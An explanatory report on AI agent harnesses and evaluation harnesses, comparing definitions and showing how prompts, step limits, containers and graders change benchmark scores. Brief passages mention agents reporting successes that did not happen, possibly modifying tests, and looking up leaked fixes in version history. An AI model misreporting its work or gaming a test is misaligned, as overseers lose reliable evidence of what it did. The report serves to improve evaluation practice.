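# AI agent harnesses and scaffolds: what the terms mean and when evaluation results can be compared

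## What stands between a language model and its benchmark score?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model joined to other software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or filling in forms. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. They usually publish the result as a single percentage beside the model's name.

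Two other pieces of software help to produce that percentage. The *agent harness* surrounds the model while it works on a task. It supplies the instructions and tools, manages the text that the model receives, and ends the attempt. The *evaluation harness* runs the whole test. It loads the tasks, starts the attempts, records and grades them, and adds up the results. Many writers call the agent harness a "scaffold", though they don't all mean the same thing, and "harness" alone can refer to either program, so this report uses the two full names. "Model" means the language model alone, and "agent" means a model and an agent harness working together. A benchmark score measures the agent, so it can change when only the agent harness changes.

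### Why a model cannot act alone

A model answers one prompt and stops. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for developers, describes a model as having no memory between calls and no loop. Given a bug report, a model can write a plausible fix, but it cannot open the faulty file, apply the fix or check whether the program now works. Asked to book a flight, it can reply that the flight is booked even though no airline has received a request. A model can write a request to use a tool, but another program has to carry it out.

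That program only has to send the model its instructions and a list of tools, recognise a tool request in the reply, execute it, add the result to the text and call the model again, repeating until a stopping rule is met. This repetition is called the agent loop. Anthropic's documentation for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same loop as its coding product Claude Code, illustrates it with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it requests the contents of two files. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and the tests pass. The fourth reply contains no tool request, so the loop ends. A cap of two turns would have ended the session before the edit, and the tests would still be failing even though the model was the same.

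An agent harness can be very small. mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the benchmark SWE-bench, has an agent class of about 100 lines of Python, according to its project page, *Nano SWE Agent*. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux command-line program, and each step adds to the history that the model receives next.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the loop as a formula in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Let *s*ₜ be everything the agent has accumulated by step *t*. The harness turns *s*ₜ into text with a function *c*, and the model produces an action *a*ₜ with probabilities π(*a*ₜ | *c*(*s*ₜ)). The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the harness computes the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ from *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ. The model receives only *c*(*s*ₜ), so even the most capable model has no access to anything in *s*ₜ that the harness leaves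 out of the text. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. That claim is disputable, but the description of the loop does not depend on it.

### Three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the bug. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected the tasks from a larger set with the help of 93 software developers (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, saying that some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data and that some of the tests reject correct work. The benchmark's procedure is still unusually well documented.

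Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete at a command line, such as compiling software, training a model or configuring a system. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has an instruction, a prepared computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. Later versions exist, and the instructions for running Terminal-Bench refer to version 4.0.0.

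GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Many require searching the web or reading an attached file, and each has one short answer that a program can check.

### One task from start to finish

One of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Robert Grosse reported the bug under the title *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checked new usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, that symbol matches the end of the text, but it also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. The human fix changed two places in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

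Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this problem, with its inputs and success criterion, a *task*, and each attempt at it a *trial*. A trial could run as follows.

The evaluation harness loads the bug report and starts a container, an isolated virtual computer that holds the Django code and everything the code needs to run. The container is the *environment*, the thing the agent acts on. The harness controls what the container includes, which could decide the result, because the project's version history contains the human repair and an agent could look it up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the research group's own runs, explains that Epoch AI prevents this by deleting all history later than the bug report and blocking network access. The evaluation harness also determines which tasks count. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because 16 do not run reliably on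 its machines. In another published run, using OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, leaving out those 16 would only change the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Next, the agent harness builds the prompt. Epoch AI's prompt contains the bug report, a description of the repository, the available tools, the remaining budget and an instruction not to modify the tests. Epoch AI points out that without that instruction, a model might sensibly reorganise code, for example by renaming a method, and then fail tests that expect the old name.

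The agent harness also determines the format in which the model must request a tool, and a correct command in the wrong format does not run. Early releases of mini-SWE-agent searched the model's ordinary text for a command. Releases from 2.0 on use tool calling, in which the model returns the command as a separate, structured item. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in mini-SWE-agent for one of their leaderboards, and they warn that results from the two series of releases are not necessarily comparable.

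Now the model produces its first reply, perhaps a command that searches Django's code for the username pattern. The model writes the reply, but the harness sends settings with each call, such as how much reasoning to do before answering. The reply also depends on the model's training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this same Django task as an example of leaked answers. Given only the task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report's details and the repair, including the new pattern, so it would hardly need to search the code.

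The agent harness extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it in the container and returns the output. It also needs rules for handling failures. In the mini-SWE-agent set-up of *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), a command may run for up to 120 seconds, and three malformed replies in a row end the attempt. A harness with a higher limit would let the same model try a fourth time. The set-up also runs each command in a fresh session, so changing folders in one command has no effect on the next. A model that does not account for this will look for files in the wrong place.

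The loop then repeats as the agent reads the file, changes the pattern and runs some tests. The complete record of the trial, with every reply, tool request and result, is the *transcript*. The harness sends the accumulated history with every call, so the total amount of text the model reads grows quickly. Suppose a history begins at 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grows by 2,000 a turn. The model reads 20,000 tokens on the tenth call and 110,000 over the first ten calls together. After fifty calls the total is 2.55 million.

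A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In a longer task than this one, the model could lose the instruction to leave the tests alone. mini-SWE-agent doesn't summarize; it keeps the existing messages and adds new ones after them.

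A *token budget* limits the text that a model may read and write during a task, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens count. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new reading and writing, plus 20 million tokens of reading that the provider has stored from an earlier call. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), counts every token by default. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* shows how to count only what the model writes, or a weighted mixture such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. A run of fifty calls like the one above would use up a budget of 500,000 tokens before its twenty-fifth call if all tokens count, but might use only a small part of it if only the model's own writing counts.

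The agent harness usually ends a trial when the model signals that it is finished, but it may also end one when the run reaches a limit on steps or time. Published limits vary widely, even among studies that use mini-SWE-agent. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) allows 250 steps and two hours per task, while *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) allows 75 steps. In the second study, the median run took 32 steps, but 820 of the 3,068 failed runs, more than a quarter, reached the limit. Some of those agents were surely stuck, and the count doesn't show how many would have succeeded with more steps.

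Scores also depend on what happens when an agent reaches its limit. Epoch AI makes the agent submit its work as it stands, while the two-hour rule in *Timeout Cascades* counts an overrun as a failure. An agent that had already made both changes to the Django file but was still rechecking them at the limit would pass under Epoch AI's rule and fail under the other. Whether the prompt mentions the limit can also affect the score. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* added a running count of commands to each result, because agents without the count often used up their allowance looking around the code and submitted no work.

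The agent produces a patch, a list of the lines it changed. SWE-bench publishes an evaluation harness that starts with a file of finished patches, which can come from any agent. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the harness prepares a container for each task, applies the patch, runs the tests, checks whether the patch resolves the issue and writes the report. One team can therefore run the agent and another can grade the patch.

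The *grader* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be code, another model or a person. Here it is a set of tests that the agent has not seen. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. For the Django task, such a test could submit a username that ends with a line break and check that it is rejected. Other tests pass on the original code and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if every required test passes.

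These tests check the *outcome*, the state in which the agent leaves the environment, not what the model wrote about it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports success at the end of its transcript. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A grader can mark a correct solution as a failure. One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That figure does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, because OpenAI picked ones that a strong model had trouble with, but it does mean that many failures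 on the hardest tasks are weak evidence about the agent's ability. Such errors also occur outside programming. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

Finally, the evaluation harness adds the result to the total. It must also handle attempts that produced no verdict, for instance because the container did not start or the patch did not apply. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists these as errors, separately from tasks whose tests ran and failed. If an agent resolves 350 of 500 tasks and ten end in errors, its score is 70.0% of all tasks or 71.4% of the 490 graded ones. Rerunning the ten that ended in errors could give a different score.

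A score that treats each attempt separately is called *pass@1*. pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

A score's *configuration* is everything that produced it: the model, the agent harness, the settings, the budgets, the environment and the grader, including the version of each.

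### How precise is a score?

Percentage points are the best unit for differences between scores. An agent whose score rises from 70% to 77% has gained 7 percentage points, but it solves 10% more tasks than before.

Part of any such difference may be luck. A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and another selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks with one attempt at each. At a pass rate of 70%, it is about 2 percentage points on 500 tasks and 4.6 on 100. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 66% to 74% on 500 tasks and from 61% to 79% on 100. Over many repetitions with fresh tasks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the agent's true pass rate.

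The difference between two agents' scores is subject to the error in both. If two agents each score near 70% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a gap of less than about 5.7 points is compatible with no real difference at the 95% level. Agents normally attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so comparing them task by task usually gives a smaller error.

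Repeated trials also help, but only with the variation in a model's output from run to run. Averaging five attempts at each task evens out much of that variation. The score still depends on which 89 tasks are in the benchmark, and repeating them doesn't reduce that source of chance.

Two leaderboards for Terminal-Bench 2.1 list the same scores with different margins, which can easily mislead a reader. Harbor, the framework that runs the benchmark, lists 83.8% ± 2.3, while the Terminal-Bench site lists 83.8% ± 1.2. Three more scores appear on both boards, at 79.3%, 78.9% and 78.4%, and Harbor's margin is about twice as wide each time. This would be expected if Harbor reports a 95% interval and the Terminal-Bench site reports a standard error. Both margins for the 83.8% score are also smaller than the 3.9 points that the formula gives for that score on 89 tasks. They probably describe only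 how much the score would vary if the same agent attempted the same 89 tasks again, not how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind.

A statistical margin of error doesn't account for choices about how the evaluation is run. For example, a step limit that cuts off slow agents lowers their scores in every run, and a larger benchmark would only measure the lowered scores more precisely.

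## What do "harness" and "scaffold" mean, and where do the definitions conflict?

AI developers borrowed both words from older trades, and neither has a standard meaning across the field. Some writers use them as synonyms. Others treat a scaffold as one part of a harness but disagree about which part. As a result, two teams can truthfully write "we used the same harness" even though their tests differ in instructions, containers or grading.

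### From horse tack to test software

In medieval French, *harneis* meant armour and war gear. By the early fourteenth century, English speakers also used "harness" for the straps that tie a horse to a cart, and by the 1690s they spoke of harnessing other forces, according to de Macedo (2026), *What makes a harness a harness*. Programmers later gave the name to software that runs other software under controlled conditions. The University of Ottawa's *Object Oriented Software Engineering* (2001) defines a test harness as "a program that automates testing of a system". Such a program typically feeds prepared inputs to a piece of code, captures the output and compares it with the expected result. It may also supply stubs and mocks, simple stand-ins for parts of the system that the test leaves out. In a standard glossary for software testers, reproduced in imbus' *The software testing technical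 terms*, the harness is one component of a larger test automation framework, so people had to explain what a harness included even before language models.

The research group EleutherAI brought the word into machine learning with its LM Evaluation Harness, which *The Two Meanings of “Harness”* dates to 2021. That program sends a fixed set of questions to a model, compares the replies with known answers and adds up the scores. It calls the model once per question and gives it no tools. This use fits the older sense of the word, because the program is testing something, in this case a model. SWE-bench kept the word for the software that grades patches. By then the thing being tested was an agent, which already had its own software around the model, and people soon called that software a harness too.

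### How "scaffold" came to mean code around a model

The early history of "scaffold" is harder to trace. AISafety.info's introductory article *what is scaffolding* calls it a "fuzzy term" whose origin in AI is unclear. The article gives one early example, a visual tool for linking several model calls so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The example is weak because *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which presents the tool, uses "scaffolds" for features that help the human designer understand what the model can do, convert its output between steps and find errors. It calls the linked sequence of model calls a "chain".

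The modern sense of "scaffold" was in use by April 2023, when Millidge's *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* described systems that "wrap a programmatic scaffold around an LLM core". Millidge compared the model to a computer's processor, the text it receives to working memory, an external database to a disk and plugins to device drivers. The scaffold was the program that determined which model calls to make and in what order. One of Millidge's examples summarizes a book by summarizing its parts and then summarizing the summaries. Millidge chose "scaffolded" over "agentized" because such a program needs no tools and doesn't decide what to do next, so it is hardly an agent.

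*Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on the risks of such systems, adopts Millidge's definition and extends it to systems with several models. It treats language agents as a subclass. AISafety.info's definition is even broader and covers any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. Taken literally, that would include EleutherAI's evaluation harness.

### How "agent harness" spread

*Agent Harness in 2026*, a developer's review, traces the term through AI companies' documents. The earliest it lists is an Anthropic post of November 26, 2025, about harnesses for long-running agents, though the phrase may well be older. On January 23, 2026, OpenAI described the harness of its coding agent Codex as the core agent loop and execution logic. The phrase "harness engineering" came into use in February, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits it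 to the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and to OpenAI. By August, Google, IBM and Microsoft were also using "harness" for the software around their models. Microsoft defined an agent harness as "runtime scaffolding", and in the documentation for its editor Visual Studio Code, it called "agent harness" the industry term for the software that coordinates an agent.

Even a single company can use "harness" in more than one way. OpenAI's January description covers the software that calls the model. In its February post on harness engineering, as *Dalek* (2026) summarizes it, the harness is an environment designed for the model, with documentation in the code repository, programs that check code style, and automatic tests of the code's structure. A company could improve all of these without changing the agent loop. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, which de Macedo cites, includes the execution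 environment in the harness, but the company's April 2026 post on managed agents separates the harness from the sandbox, the isolated space where code runs.

### Published definitions side by side

The definitions in the table were written for different purposes. Ai2, a non-profit institute that develops open models, explains the terms in the announcement of its evaluation tool, *olmo-eval* (2026). The Epoch AI definition comes from a newsletter post on why benchmark scores are hard to compare. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of research and products, as is the work by Guo and colleagues. De Macedo aimed for a definition that would settle whether any given system is an agent harness.

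| Source | Date | Term | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millidge | April 2023 | Scaffold | Code that links model calls | The model; memory and plugins, which are separate components |
| Epoch AI | About the end of 2025 | Scaffold | The software that operates the agent, with its prompts, sampling settings and tools | The execution environment; scoring; the service that supplies the model |
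| Anthropic | January 2026 | Agent harness, or scaffold | Processing inputs, coordinating tool calls, returning results | Running and grading the test |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Evaluation harness | Providing instructions and tools; running tasks; recording, grading and adding up results | The system that lets the model act as an agent |
| Meng and colleagues | April 2026 | Agent harness | Execution loop, tool registry, context manager, state store, lifecycle hooks, evaluation interface | The model; toolkits for building agents; platforms for managing them |
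| Hugging Face | May 2026 | Scaffolding | System prompt, tool descriptions, interpretation of replies, context | The execution loop |
| Hugging Face | May 2026 | Harness, narrow sense | Calling the model, handling tool calls and errors, stopping | Instructions and tool descriptions |
| Ai2 | June 2026 | Harness | Model provider, tools, scaffold, sandboxes, auxiliary providers | The benchmark's data, the way it builds requests, and its scoring |
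| Ai2 | June 2026 | Scaffold | The loop for tasks with several turns | Tools and sandboxes, which are other parts of the harness |
| de Macedo | June 2026 | Agent harness | Agent loop, tool interface, context management, control mechanisms | Evaluation harnesses, fixed pipelines, code completion, kits for building agents |
| Guo and colleagues | June 2026 | Execution harness | Observation interface, context manager, control loop, action interface, state store, verification and governance | The model or models |

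The definitions from Hugging Face and Ai2 conflict most directly. Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop that calls the model and "scaffold" for the material the model works from. Ai2 uses "scaffold" for the loop and "harness" for a larger package that contains it. If a developer replaces the loop but keeps the prompt and tools, only the harness changes under Hugging Face's definitions, while both the scaffold and the harness change under Ai2's.

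Hugging Face's glossary lists context management under scaffolding, but its entry on context engineering says the harness manages the context during a run, so the boundary between the two is not entirely clear. The glossary also acknowledges that, for products such as Claude Code and Codex, "harness" means everything except the model. It recommends distinguishing harness from scaffold mainly in cases such as training pipelines, where developers have to think about the two layers separately.

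Anthropic's two definitions also overlap, though less obviously. The evaluation harness "provides instructions and tools", while the agent harness coordinates tool calls. The overlap matters little when a team tests a finished product, which includes its own tools and needs only a task. But the definitions distinguish two functions, and they are harder to apply when one program performs both. During a test that requires tools, for example, olmo-eval runs them, feeds the results back to the model and scores the answer.

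Definitions also differ on where to put sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Epoch AI includes these settings in the scaffold, while Ai2's example code makes temperature part of the task, along with the data and the scoring rule. A report that names only the scaffold would therefore cover the temperature under Epoch AI's definition but not under Ai2's.

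### Attempts at a formal definition

Meng and colleagues define an agent harness as *H* = (*E*, *T*, *C*, *S*, *L*, *V*). They derived the six parts from common failures of agents in use:

- *E*, the execution loop, handles the order of turns, the conditions for stopping and recovery from errors. It guards against runs that never end.
- *T*, the tool registry, lists the available tools, checks the model's requests and sends them to the right place.
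- *C*, the context manager, selects what the model receives on each turn.
- *S*, the state store, saves progress across turns, and sometimes across sessions, so that a run can resume after a failure.
- *L*, the lifecycle hooks, are points before and after each call where other code can check permissions or write a log.
- *V*, the evaluation interface, records actions, intermediate states and signs of success in a standard format.

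Both *L* and *V* can produce records. An ordinary log might show only that the agent ran a command, while a *V* record would also show the command's place in the sequence of actions, its arguments, its result and the tokens used, so that an outside program could assess whether the command helped.

Including *V* makes the agent harness partly responsible for evaluation, but *V* only supplies evidence that a grader can use. Meng and colleagues describe EleutherAI's evaluation harness as a narrower system that implements *V* and none of the other five parts. That is hard to reconcile with their definition, because *V* only records, while EleutherAI's program chooses the questions, calls the model and scores the answers.

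They also change what counts as a harness. At first they require only *E* and *T*, and reserve "full-stack harness" for a reliable system with all six parts. Requiring all six would exclude much of the field, since *V* was partial or missing in 14 of the 22 systems they compared. But they later say that *S* and *L* distinguish a harness from a chatbot. A program with a loop and tools but no saved state is therefore a harness under the first definition and a chatbot under the second.

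They propose a mathematical test for the loop itself. They model it as a set of states *Q*, such as "waiting for a tool result", a set of events Σ, such as an error, and a function δ: *Q* × Σ → *Q* that gives the next state. If a tool call fails and δ has no entry for that event, the run is not guaranteed to end. For this reason, they don't count ReAct, an early loop that alternates reasoning with actions, as a harness. But a programmer could add the missing error handling in a few lines, so the test classifies a particular implementation, and one program called ReAct could pass while another fails.

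Guo and colleagues also divide the harness into six parts, but some of their letters have different meanings. Their *L* is the control loop, which Meng and colleagues call *E*, and their *V* covers verification and governance while the agent works. A harness "without *L*" therefore lacks hooks as Meng and colleagues use the letter, but cannot run as Guo and colleagues use it. Guo and colleagues also let the model part of the formula include several models, so swapping the model that handles a subtask would leave the harness unchanged. But in olmo-eval, a helper model can be part of the harness. *Agent Harness Engineering*, another survey from 2026, divides the harness into seven layers.

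De Macedo takes a stricter approach, with four conditions that a system must meet in full:

1. It runs a loop in which the next step depends on what the agent has just observed.
2. It gives the model tools that can change an external environment as well as read it.
3. It chooses what enters and leaves the context according to content. Cutting old text when space runs out does not count.
4. It has at least one control, such as a cap on tool calls, that works whether or not the model cooperates.

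These conditions exclude code completion, which suggests text at the cursor and has no loop, and pipelines that always take the same steps. They also exclude evaluation harnesses, whose loop only moves from task to task and leaves the steps within each task to the agent.

Under de Macedo's third condition, mini-SWE-agent would be a "naive wrapper" and not an agent harness, because it keeps its whole history and does not select by content. It does qualify under Meng and colleagues' minimum of a loop and tools. De Macedo applied the test to six well-known systems, and all of them passed. But de Macedo chose them because they were already known as harnesses, and acknowledges that their passing proves little. A small harness built for research would have been a harder case.

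The fourth condition conflicts with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which leaves reasoning entirely to the model and specifies that the harness "does not second-guess model outputs". De Macedo wants the harness to second-guess some outputs, because an agent may report a success that did not happen. One of de Macedo's examples is a loop that reruns a project's tests after each step and accepts the work only when they pass.

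### Where five parts of an evaluation belong

The set-up for an agent fixing the Django username bug includes a system prompt with standing instructions, a rule for retrying failed calls, a sandbox where commands run, a step limit and a grader. The next table sorts these five parts under each definition. An asterisk marks a placement based on a definition's general wording or its source's examples.

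| Definition | System prompt | Retry rule | Sandbox | Step limit | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Either harness* | Agent harness* | Environment* | Agent harness* or grader* | Evaluation harness |
| Hugging Face, narrow sense | Scaffold | Harness | Environment* | Harness | Evaluation harness* |
| Epoch AI | Scaffold | Scaffold* | Environment | Scaffold* | Scoring |
| Ai2 | Task* | Scaffold* | Harness | Scaffold* | Task; a judge model may belong to the harness* |
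| Meng and colleagues | Harness (*C*)* | Harness (*E*) | No clear place | Harness (*E*) | Outside, using records from *V* |
| Guo and colleagues | Harness (*C*)* | Harness (*V*)* | Harness | Harness (*L*)* | Outside* |
| de Macedo | Harness* | Harness, optional | Harness | Harness | Evaluation harness |

These sources disagree most clearly about the sandbox. De Macedo counts it as a strong control mechanism because it limits what the agent can do even if the model ignores its instructions. Epoch AI treats it as part of the environment. The first view suits someone who wants to make a product safe, and the second suits someone running a benchmark, for whom the sandbox is where the task happens.

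A retry rule can belong to the agent harness or the evaluation harness, depending on what it repeats. If a command times out and the agent harness runs it again, the retry is part of the attempt. An evaluation harness may restart the whole question. In an experiment on the companies that host open models, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times after an error and counted it as a failure if the errors persisted. For its published benchmark results, Epoch AI normally clears all such errors before it reports a score. The choice of policy can change the score even when the software that operates the agent stays the same.

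A step limit can also be part of the grader. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-service agent has to process a refund, and a rule in the grading section allows ten turns. An agent that needs twelve could finish the refund and still fail the test. If the agent harness enforced the limit instead, it would stop the agent after ten turns, and the test would also record a failure, but the customer would have no refund. Meng and colleagues put the step limit in *E*, but suggest that a component that enforces a token budget could be a lifecycle hook, *L*.

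Most of these definitions keep the final grader out of the agent harness. Other accounts are less clear. For example, *Dalek* reports a definition by Weng in which the harness also "evaluates results". De Macedo's distinction of timing helps, because the same code could be either a verifier or a grader. A test is a verifier inside the agent harness if the agent runs it during its attempt and uses the result to decide what to do next, and a grader if the evaluation harness runs it after the attempt has ended.

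### What "we used the same harness" can mean

Suppose that two teams test the same model on the Django bug and both report that they used the same harness.

If two teams say they used the same harness and mean SWE-bench's evaluation harness, the same software graded both teams' patches. Their agents may still have differed, since one team could have produced its patch with mini-SWE-agent and the other with Claude Code.

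Under Hugging Face's narrow definition, the sentence means that both teams used the same loop, error handling and stopping rule. Their instructions could still differ. For example, only one team's prompt might have told the model not to change the tests.

In one post, Epoch AI usually writes "scaffold" but once uses "harness", apparently with the same meaning. If the words are used that way, two teams with the same harness also have the same prompts, tools and sampling settings. Their containers may still differ, for instance if only one team removed the version history that contains the human-written fix.

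Under Ai2's definition, the sandbox is part of the harness, so the two sandboxes would match. The question wording, temperature and scoring rule belong to the task, so the sentence does not cover them. Ai2 intended olmo-eval to let developers keep the harness and change the task.

Companies make such statements about their products too. According to *Agent Harness in 2026*, Google states that the Antigravity agent it runs for customers uses the same harness as its Antigravity code editor. This means the two products share software for running the agent, but an agent may not have the same files, permissions or computing power in both, so a benchmark score from one might not carry over to the other.

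A negative result can cause the same confusion. If a team reports that changing the scaffold had no effect, a reader who uses Hugging Face's definition will conclude that the prompts and tool descriptions made no difference, while one who uses Ai2's will conclude that the loop didn't.

### Should the field adopt one vocabulary?

De Macedo argues against loose usage because it prevents researchers from comparing systems and from working out which design is responsible for a result. A researcher has to know where a harness ends before measuring what it contributes. Meng and colleagues similarly point out that if "agent harness" covers anything that wraps a model, a set of prompt templates and an engine that coordinates many agents count as the same kind of thing, and comparing them explains little.

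Hugging Face's glossary offers a practical mental model of "harness" and "scaffold" and explicitly does not try to enforce one correct vocabulary, since different frameworks already use the same words differently. It began when one of its authors heard many explanations of the two terms at a research conference and asked why they didn't agree.

*Agent Harness in 2026* found that companies repeatedly associate the harness with the agent loop, context, tools, state and control over what the agent may do, but it found no definition from a standards body that they all follow. This shared meaning is probably enough for ordinary conversation, and a developer who hears that Claude Code is a harness will not be badly misled.

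Two surveys from 2026 divide the harness into six parts, a third divides it into seven, and de Macedo's paper from the same year divides it into four. The four papers also disagree about whether a simple loop with tools counts as a harness. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself. A function that belongs to the harness in one system may therefore belong to the model in the next, so a fixed list of parts would need regular revision.

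The stronger objection to relying on a standard definition is that two systems can meet it and still have different prompts, tools and limits. De Macedo's four-condition test can establish that Codex and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, are both agent harnesses, but not that two teams held the same things constant. Agreeing on what "harness" means would remove some misunderstandings, such as those caused by the reversed meanings at Hugging Face and Ai2. To make their scores comparable, teams would still have to name the parts they kept the same and the parts they changed.

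## Can two results carry the same name and come from different tests?

Snorkel AI, a company that builds datasets and benchmarks, lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Each of these three rows shows a model, a benchmark and a percentage, but no agent harness. A row for another benchmark on the same page does include a harness, in the entry "GPT-6 Astra (mini-SWE)".

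If a second laboratory published 60% for Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the two rows could have the same labels but come from different tests. The laboratories could have used different agent harnesses, or different releases of the same one. The name "Opus 5.5" doesn't show how much reasoning the model did before it answered. "Terminal-Bench 4.0" identifies its tasks more exactly than most benchmark names do, but it doesn't show how much memory each container actually had. The percentage could be an average of five attempts or the result of one, and the laboratory may have counted crashed runs as failures or left them out.

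### Benchmark names

The problem is older than agents. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark in question was MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and has four options for each question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran MMLU on the same questions but had different ways of determining the model's answer:

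- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counted as the answer, even if the model would really have written some other word.
- HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, had the model write its answer and accepted only the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

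LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's. The models' ranking also changed. Falcon 40B was 7.8 points behind LLaMA 65B with the original program but 3.9 points ahead with EleutherAI's. No fixed correction would convert one score into the other, because some weak models scored higher with EleutherAI's program. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored 26.2% with the original and 33.3% with EleutherAI's.

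EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their version to match the original, so even "MMLU in EleutherAI's harness" can refer to either of two tests, depending on the date. A year later, MMLU scores were still so hard to compare that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) ran the models itself. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standardized prompts, and the centre published every prompt and prediction.

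GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. It also has four options per question and leaves an evaluator little to vary, but Epoch AI found that four libraries that run it use four different prompts and three different default temperatures.

| Library | Instruction to reason | Form of the answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | "Let's think step by step" | Not specified | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
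| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step before answering | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | The letter of the chosen option | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | None | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Naming the library wouldn't always identify the prompt either, since EleutherAI's has other templates for other types of model and evaluation.

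Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points is about 12 answers, and a test this small could easily miss a real effect of two or three points. Prompt wording may still have a small effect, but it is an unlikely explanation for a large gap between two modern reasoning models on this benchmark. Epoch AI also found that the GPQA Diamond scores published by AI developers agree with independent runs.

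Evaluators run different numbers of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. OpenAI ran 477 for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems, and 477 again for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then repaired the other 11 and used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484, including one for which it amended the list of tests.

The effect of the missing tasks is probably small, though the count alone isn't enough to establish that. Suppose a model solves 350 of 477 tasks, or 73.4%. On all 500, it would score 70.0% if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 74.6% if it solved them all. Epoch AI, which omitted 16 tasks, calculates that the omission could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects a far smaller difference because agents on one of SWE-bench's own leaderboards had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

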